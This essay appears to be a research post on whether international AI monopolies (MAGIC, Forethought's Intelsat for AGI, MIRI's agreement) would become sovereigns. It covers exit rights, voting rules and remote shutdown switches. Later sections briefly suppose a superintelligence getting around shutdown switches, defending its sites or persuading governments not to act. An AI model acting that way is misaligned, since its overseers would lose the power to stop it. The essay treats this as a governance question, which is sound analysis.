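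The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a gunman to show why force alone is not enough to make a sovereign. A gunman can make a bank clerk hand over money, but nobody would say the clerk had a duty to pay. People under a legal system treat its rules as reasons to act and criticise one another for breaking them. A body that can hold its members only by force dominates them without governing them, until their officials and courts routinely carry out its orders.

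A better test of whether an AI monopoly is sovereign would therefore be who can change the rules, including those on leaving, without each member's consent, who could enforce them against an unwilling member, and whether members treat the results as law. The answers may differ between members, since a treaty can bind New Zealand and leave the United States free. As the Warsaw Pact showed, the sovereign may also be one of the members rather than the organisation.

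### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC's monopoly in far more detail than how it would be governed. Their proposal contains no exit terms or voting rules, and they explicitly leave it to others to work out the legislation needed to enforce the ban. Under the general law of treaties, members would presumably have no right to withdraw, but only because the founders had not provided one.

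Enforcement would depend entirely on member governments, which would have to police cloud companies and withhold chips. MAGIC would have a heavily guarded building but no army. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both the United States and China. If Singapore hosted MAGIC, it could cut off the building's electricity. MAGIC's scientists would face prison for revealing secrets, but a national court would have to convict them.

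When it opened, MAGIC would not be a sovereign, even if its treaty expressly forbade withdrawal, because it would depend on states for its territory, police and chips. Two gaps in the plan could later make it one. The training limit is supposed to fall as algorithms improve, and if MAGIC could lower it without asking the members, it would be making law for the whole world. Many members would also have no access to its internal research, so they would have to trust its account of what it had built. If MAGIC developed general-purpose AI powerful enough to end its dependence on the members, the proposal does not settle who would control that AI.

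### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's draft treaty has no exit clause either, but its voting rules matter more. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, which takes two-thirds of the votes, so a member could be bound by new terms it voted against. Even the EU cannot bind a member this way, because every member has to ratify changes to its main treaties.

The smaller founders' protection depends on which part of the plan applies. The main proposal requires a major decision to have two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block an amendment. The draft treaty leaves out the founder requirement. If other countries bought the 23 per cent of equity reserved for later members, they and the United States would together hold 75 per cent and could rewrite the treaty over the objections of all eight other founders. Changing the limit on training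 runs is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently do it alone.

Nobody could outvote the United States in this way or enforce the treaty against it. The project would be close to a sovereign over frontier AI for New Zealand, but more like Kant's congress for the United States, which would be restrained mainly by the split weights and shared off-switches. If those failed, the project would resemble the Warsaw Pact, in which the strongest member kept the others from leaving.

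The strongest reason not to call the project a sovereign is that it is meant to be temporary. Jean Bodin, the French lawyer who gave sovereignty its modern definition in 1576, held that it must be perpetual. A Roman dictator could give almost any order, but for no more than six months, so Bodin regarded him as a trustee rather than a sovereign. However, the draft leaves open what happens if the members cannot agree on permanent arrangements by the deadline. By then the project might have superintelligence, and whoever controlled it could refuse to let the arrangement lapse, much as Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life in 44 BC.

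### MIRI's agreement

MIRI's agreement does not forbid any state from leaving, and it keeps the Non-Proliferation Treaty's description of withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty. If banning formal exit were what makes a sovereign, the agreement would count as an ordinary treaty among equals. It looks much less like one under the corrected test.

The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can amend the agreement by itself. Other members may send it recommendations, which it need not adopt, and amendments take effect as soon as Council members agree. Scher and colleagues comment that major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but the article requires only the Council's agreement. The earlier version from If Anyone Builds It protected ordinary members far better, because any party could block an amendment by objecting.

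Suppose that Brazil joined. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a model above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in its data centre. Brazil would have to open any site the Council suspected, and if the Council found a violation, it could order Brazil to surrender its AI chips. Brazil could also end up bound by rules it had not seen when it signed. It could give notice of withdrawal, but it would lose its large clusters in the process and could still face military strikes if it started again.

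Brazil would still govern itself in everything else. The Council would have no troops of its own; American and Chinese forces would do the enforcing. The closest historical parallel may be a condominium, a territory ruled jointly by two states. Britain and France governed the New Hebrides, in the Pacific, this way from 1906 to 1980. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would jointly govern one technology in every other country.

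Neither of the two governments would have a superior. Each could veto decisions by the Council and the technical body, would run its own checks on the other, and could leave. Only the other's power would restrain it, much as under the Cold War nuclear treaties. The two governments would therefore be sovereign over the other members in this field, and the organisation would be their instrument.

MIRI does not necessarily want the United States and China to keep control of the Council. Scher and colleagues leave its final membership to negotiation, and expect strong countries to join only if the terms suit them. A Council of fifteen, as in the earlier version, would be harder for any two states to control. It would also look more like a government in its own right, because it could outvote the United States and China.

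### Whether controlling one technology amounts to government

Supporters of any of these plans could object that running one technology is not government. The original Intelsat, for example, ran a vital global satellite service for decades without being seen as a world government. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, its members voted in proportion to how much they used the network, and it became a private company in 2001.

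Hobbes would accept this objection for some powers. He thought a ruler could give away rights such as coining money and remain sovereign, because the ruler could still protect the subjects. Twenty-one EU countries have in effect done this by adopting the euro. But whoever commands the army is sovereign "without other institution", because that person can take the remaining powers. So the objection depends on whether frontier AI is more like coinage or an army.

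Forethought calls AGI a "fundamentally general-purpose technology" and expects people to use it mainly for business. Unlike a satellite network, which carries messages, AGI could also design weapons, plan military operations and break into computer systems. Anyone with sole control of it would have an advantage in every field where skilled work matters.

A successful Intelsat for AGI would also acquire several of Hobbes's marks of sovereignty. It could fund itself from profits instead of taxes. It could punish countries by cutting them out of trade in AI and reward them with access to its models. Its rules for how those models behave would affect what much of humanity reads, which would give it some of the power over doctrines that Hobbes reserved for the sovereign. It would still lack an army, unless its AI could build one or disable everyone else's. Forethought thinks a superintelligence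 might do both if AI progress is very fast and one project is far ahead.

The objection is right about present AI. The best models run in buildings that a government can enter, on electricity that it can switch off, and ministries and armies still work without them. The reply becomes convincing only if the monopolist's AI can replace most human labour or defeat other states' forces. Nobody knows when or whether that will happen, so it goes too far to claim that an AI monopoly would be a world sovereign from its first day.

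This reply applies less to MIRI's agreement, because its governing body would have no frontier AI to use against anyone. But that body would control the chips that run existing models. If hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on those models, taking away a country's chips would be like cutting off its electricity. That is a great deal of power, but the United States and China could use it only to stop activities, whereas a project with its own superintelligence could also carry them out.

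The members of a joint project would also have trouble telling when it had become powerful enough to rule them. The project's own staff would have the best evidence, because they would see what an unreleased model could do before any outside government did. A member might keep its legal powers, board seat and voting share, and learn only later that it could no longer enforce them.

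## What is lost without a right to leave, and what could replace it

An unhappy member of an organisation can complain or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses "voice" and "exit" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. An AI monopoly that blocked exit would leave its members with only voice, and Hirschman's work suggests that complaints count for less when the people complaining cannot leave.

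### Why complaints need an exit

Hirschman got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which performed badly without provoking much demand for reform. As Lowenstein (2025) retells it, the angriest freight customers switched to private truckers, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. Easy exit can therefore protect a bad organisation. Lowenstein adds that Cuba's government has tolerated some emigration because it reduces the risk of unrest. But Hirschman also thought that voice works only if exit is possible, because managers can safely ignore customers who have no alternative.

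Hirschman argued in a 1993 essay that East Germany showed both effects. For decades, discontented people left for the West when they could, which weakened the opposition at home. In 1989 tens of thousands left through Hungary within weeks, and their departure encouraged those who stayed to protest in the streets.

The ability to leave has also restrained governments. Hirschman's 1978 article *Exit, Voice, and the State* describes how wealthy people in the eighteenth century became more able to leave as more of their property became movable. Montesquieu had welcomed this because merchants would move their money abroad if a ruler treated them badly. Landowners lacked this protection because they could not take their land with them. A state that must surrender its chips when it leaves an AI agreement is in the same position as those landowners.

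Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book of that name, describes having neither exit nor voice as a sign of oppression. The smaller members of Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI would come fairly close to this. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the plan's core idea is to give countries other than the United States meaningful influence over only a few decisions. This makes the plan easier for Washington to accept, but it gives the other members little voice to make up for having no exit.

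### When there is nowhere else to go

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives exit even more weight than Hirschman does. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he argues that a community may live by almost any rules, including illiberal ones, as long as its members are free to leave. He pictures a good society as a group of islands with no single authority over them. Critics such as Susan Moller Okin replied that the people a community treats worst, often women and girls, are usually the least able to leave.

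In an earlier article, Kukathas wrote that real freedom of exit requires a wider society that will accept those who leave. A global AI monopoly would remove that wider society, at least for frontier AI. A country that left could not join a rival project or buy a better model elsewhere, because nobody else would be allowed to make one. Even a generous exit clause would be of little use to a country that was not strong enough to start again alone.

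In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant preferred many separate states, even hostile ones, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. His prediction of collapse depends on distant officials being hard to supervise. A government with very capable AI could watch every province closely, so a modern world despotism might last much longer than Kant expected.

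The American economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 chapter, that outside rivals make dictatorships less secure. The worst dictatorships of the twentieth century always had to compete with freer and richer countries. Those countries could defeat them in war, and their prosperity showed people living under dictatorship, including some of the rulers, that the system had failed. A totalitarian world government would face neither danger. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance, which he admitted was a guess, that such a government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

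Members of an AI monopoly would still be separate countries with their own newspapers, courts and armies, so the monopoly would not be totalitarian in itself. People could still compare the countries, but they would have no other frontier AI project to compare with the monopoly's. If its directors announced that a model was safe, or that nobody could build a safe one for another ten years, no independent laboratory could train a similar model to check. Outside researchers could test whatever the project released, but this would help them check the claim about safety more than the ten-year forecast.

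### The case against a right to leave

Governments can also use the right to leave to demand favours. Lipscy gives several cases in *Renegotiating the World Order*. Brazil and Spain announced in June 1926 that they would leave the League of Nations because Germany was getting a permanent seat on its Council and they were not. The Council's permanent members refused their demands and offered "semi-permanent" seats instead. Spain changed its mind, but Brazil left for good. In 1984 the United States demanded that UNESCO give more say to its main funders, and left when it did not get this. Serious reform came only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years.

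Lipscy argues that such threats work when members have good alternatives. In the 1980s, Japan demanded more influence in both the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and it succeeded much faster at the World Bank. A government can give development aid through many other channels, so the Bank had to take the threat seriously. The Fund manages financial crises, which are much harder to handle outside a single global institution.

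Most members would have no alternative to an AI monopoly, as with the Fund. The United States would be an exception, as would China if it joined, since both could build frontier AI alone. A right to leave would therefore give the most bargaining power to the countries that already had the most. The United States could win concessions on almost anything by threatening to leave, but New Zealand would gain nothing by doing so.

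Exit can also harm people outside the bargain. A customer who stops using a railway does not endanger the other passengers, but a country that leaves to train a dangerous model might endanger everyone. Hirschman's argument therefore supports a right to leave only where those who stay can survive the departure.

So the best replacement for exit would protect weak members from strong ones without letting anyone restart the race. Each candidate's value depends on who could use it, against whom, and whether it would still work once the project had superintelligence.

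### A fixed term

Forethought's plan sets a deadline for replacing the project's founding terms, at most five years after AGI and no later than 2045. Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very hard and that people will do it better after more thought and with AI's help.

The model is Intelsat, whose founders accepted American dominance in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate. The 1964 agreement, in the text printed by the UK Foreign Office, set a timetable:

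- By 1 January 1969, Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements in a report representing "all shades of opinion".
- The United States had to call a conference within three months of that report.
- The parties would try to bring the new terms into force by 1 January 1970.
- Until the new terms took effect, the old ones would continue.

The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in February 1969. Governments agreed on a text in May 1971, after three rounds of the conference, and the new treaty took effect in February 1973, three years late. According to Forethought, the treaty capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, down from an initial 60.1 per cent. It also took management of the satellites away from COMSAT, the American company that had run them from the start.

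The United States could have refused the new treaty. The treaty needed acceptance by two-thirds of the old parties, and these had to hold two-thirds of the investment quotas, which also determined votes. The interim rules guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent of the quotas, so the other parties could not replace the old terms without its consent. The old terms would have stayed in force in the meantime, so the United States lost nothing by delaying.

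They had reasons to agree anyway. Forethought reports that everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and that the United States knowingly gave up later influence for speed and early control. The United States also needed other countries to provide ground stations and radio frequencies.

By the time of the talks, members could also see alternatives to Intelsat. Marcellus Snow, an economist who studied the organisation, calls the question of rival satellite systems "easily the most controversial" one in the renegotiation. Canada, Indonesia, several European countries and the Arab states all had systems of their own built, planned or under discussion. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) in effect let members withdraw partly while remaining in the organisation. They could set up separate international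 systems after consulting the others, who could only make a recommendation. Systems used solely for national security were exempt.

An AI monopoly could not copy those rules, because almost any government could claim that its frontier model served national security. The American lead might also grow after AGI, and Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to trade away future influence. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the members would be renegotiating when whoever controlled the project least needed their agreement.

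The founders could improve their chances by choosing what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms continue, as they did at Intelsat, the strongest member gains by stalling. If the treaty expires, the ban on outside training ends and the race resumes, while the project keeps its models. Alternatively, the American share of the vote could fall automatically to 40 per cent on the deadline. The United States could still block any decision that needed two-thirds of the votes, but it could no longer make ordinary decisions alone. That would give it a reason to negotiate, as long as the vote still controlled the project's staff and machines.

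### Agreed conditions for ending the limits

Finke's agreement would restrict training for five years and then raise the limit in steps as AI met agreed safety conditions. Ideally, members would have less reason to want to leave, because they could expect the limits to loosen as the danger passed.

The eight sets of treaties that Finke reviewed offer no model for such conditions. They explain how one state can withdraw, but none defines the point at which its purpose is achieved and everybody may stop. Finke considers several candidates for AI and finds problems with all of them:

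- A council of experts could judge whether the risk had fallen. Governments might disagree with its values as well as its science, for example on how to weigh mass unemployment against a small chance of extinction.
- The limit could rise after a period without serious AI accidents. A company or state that wanted to keep the ban could cause accidents on purpose, and a good record with weak models says little about stronger ones.
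- Developers could have to pass a technical test, such as building a capable model that nobody can trick into producing harmful output. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none of them broke it on all ten test tasks. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke treats accuracy, meaning whether a condition tracks the real danger, as the most important quality of a condition. How much sovereignty the condition leaves the parties ranks second, ahead of how easily they can verify it and whether it has worked in past treaties.

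Any party could end the limits for everyone by refusing to renew them. This gives small states real power, but it also lets one impatient government restart the race on a known date. Finke notes that companies expecting the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing. Letting a chosen group of parties decide instead would remove the risk that a single refusal ends the limits, but it would also remove most of the small states' power.

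If a ban succeeds, nobody has superintelligence, so no party should gain the power to ignore the others before the review. Under a monopoly, outsiders could start training again if the limits were relaxed, but they would be far behind, and the project would keep everything it had built.

### Votes to block and votes to dissolve

Supermajority rules give members a say even if they cannot leave. The original Intelsat required supermajorities for fourteen kinds of decision. For these, the United States needed the support of members with a further 12.5 per cent of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. On a few urgent matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans alone could delay those decisions but not block them. Forethought found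 that, in practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

A supermajority rule helps stop bad new decisions, such as releasing dangerous weights, but it helps much less against a bad existing arrangement because it also makes that arrangement hard to change. A member with a right to leave can use it over an old grievance as well as a new one.

The members could therefore also have the power to dissolve the project together. The League of Nations ended this way in April 1946, when its assembly voted to close it and hand its property to the UN. A joint vote is safer than individual exit because everybody stops at once, so nobody gains a head start. But it does not help a lone member with a grievance, and under Forethought's plan it would not help even if all the others agreed, because they would have at most 48 per cent of the votes and a treaty amendment needs two-thirds.

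Intelsat's 1971 treaty allowed members to amend it over a dominant shareholder's objection. Amendments normally needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the investment, but 85 per cent of the members could approve one regardless of how much they had invested. Among the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI, the same rule would let any eight overrule the ninth, even if the ninth were the United States. The United States accepted this rule in 1971, but it could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. It would be less likely to accept the rule in a treaty it could not leave.

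Members voting to dissolve an AI project would also have to decide what happens to its models. Deleting them might be safest, but members could not be sure that no copies remained. Giving each of the nine members a copy would create nine frontier projects.

Once the project had superintelligence, a vote would matter only if the people and machines running the project obeyed it. The rules the AI must follow are already a major decision in Forethought's plan, so the members could have it trained to refuse orders that lack the required majority and to accept a vote to shut it down. This training could restrain the strongest member better than any court, but if it failed, or if somebody secretly built a second model without the rule, the votes would be worthless.

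### Letting members stop the project

Some designs would give states the means to stop the project by force if votes failed. Under one, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, an international body would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few monitored sites and develop AI there. The body could cut off members that broke the rules, but a large enough minority of members could switch off its chips remotely. In an extreme case, a single state with the right weapons could destroy the sites, which would be far from cities.

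This comes closer to replacing exit than the other substitutes do, because states could use it without the strongest member's consent. It may even be fairer than exit, since a group of small countries could stop the project even though none of them could build frontier AI alone. But only well-armed states could use the second method.

The hard choice is how many states it should take to switch off the chips. Suppose that each of nine members has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of wanting to stop the project for a bad reason, such as extorting money. Suppose also that the strongest member tries to seize the project, and that each of the other eight has a 50 per cent chance of being willing to act. If the members decide independently, the chances are:

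| Members needed to stop the project | Chance of a stop for bad reasons in a year | Chance of a stop when the strongest member seizes control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 5% | 86% |
| 6 | Under 0.1% | 14% |

A threshold of about a third works best with these invented numbers, but real governments would not decide independently. Allies of the strongest member might hold back together, or several members might combine to demand a larger share of the profits. The threat of a shutdown would then be as useful for extortion as the threat to leave, and more damaging if hospitals and banks depended on the project's models.

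The means of stopping the project would work best before it had superintelligence. After that, the AI might find a way around the switches, defend its sites against missiles or persuade enough governments not to act. Members would need to act early, on incomplete evidence, and an unsure government might wait too long. Members could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on a test result that would pause the project until they voted to resume.

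### Bargaining before the winner is known

All these safeguards are easier to agree on while several countries still think they might lose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this argument about the United States and China. Each could promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first, but it would have no reason to offer this once it had won. Both should prefer the deal to a gamble, since most people value a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources more than a one-in-five chance of everything.

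The room for a deal shrinks as the leader becomes more likely to win. Suppose, for example, that a government values a share *s* of the future at √*s*, so that going from nothing to a tenth matters more than going from nine-tenths to everything. A chance *p* of winning everything is then worth *p*, the same as a certain share of *p*². If the leader has an 80 per cent chance and its rival 20 per cent, the leader will accept any share above 64 per cent and the rival any share above 4 per cent, so both gain from any split that gives the leader between 64 and 96 per cent. If the leader's chance is 99 per cent, it will want at least 98 per cent, which leaves at most 2 per cent for the rival, and if it is certain to win, it will not accept any split.

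The calculation assumes that governments care about how much they get. A government that wants above all to dominate a rival might refuse 96 per cent. The argument also doesn't help countries like New Zealand, which have almost no chance of building superintelligence first. Uncertainty about the winner gives nobody a reason to offer them a share, so they have to bargain with something else the leader needs.

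The deal must also hold after one side has won. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that making such promises credible would be very challenging, though it suggests that AI might help. A signed agreement alone would not bind a winner that nobody could punish. The losing side would need protections already in place, such as data centres and parts of the chip supply chain on its own territory, or trained-in limits on the AI that this side had been able to check.

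Forethought's timetable puts the final bargain on the wrong side of this line, because the deadline falls up to five years after AGI. Forethought still has a good reason for waiting, since nobody knows enough today to write a permanent constitution for a world with superintelligence. Before training begins, the founders could fix how many of them must approve the permanent arrangements and what minimum share each will keep, and leave the rest until they understand the technology better.

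The smaller founders could get better terms by negotiating together. European governments did this in the Intelsat talks because it increased their bargaining power, and Forethought recommends that a group of democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States. The four founders that the chip industry depends on could threaten to withhold supplies, but Forethought points out that the United States might stop needing them once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. These four founders would therefore have to get their terms before delivering the equipment.
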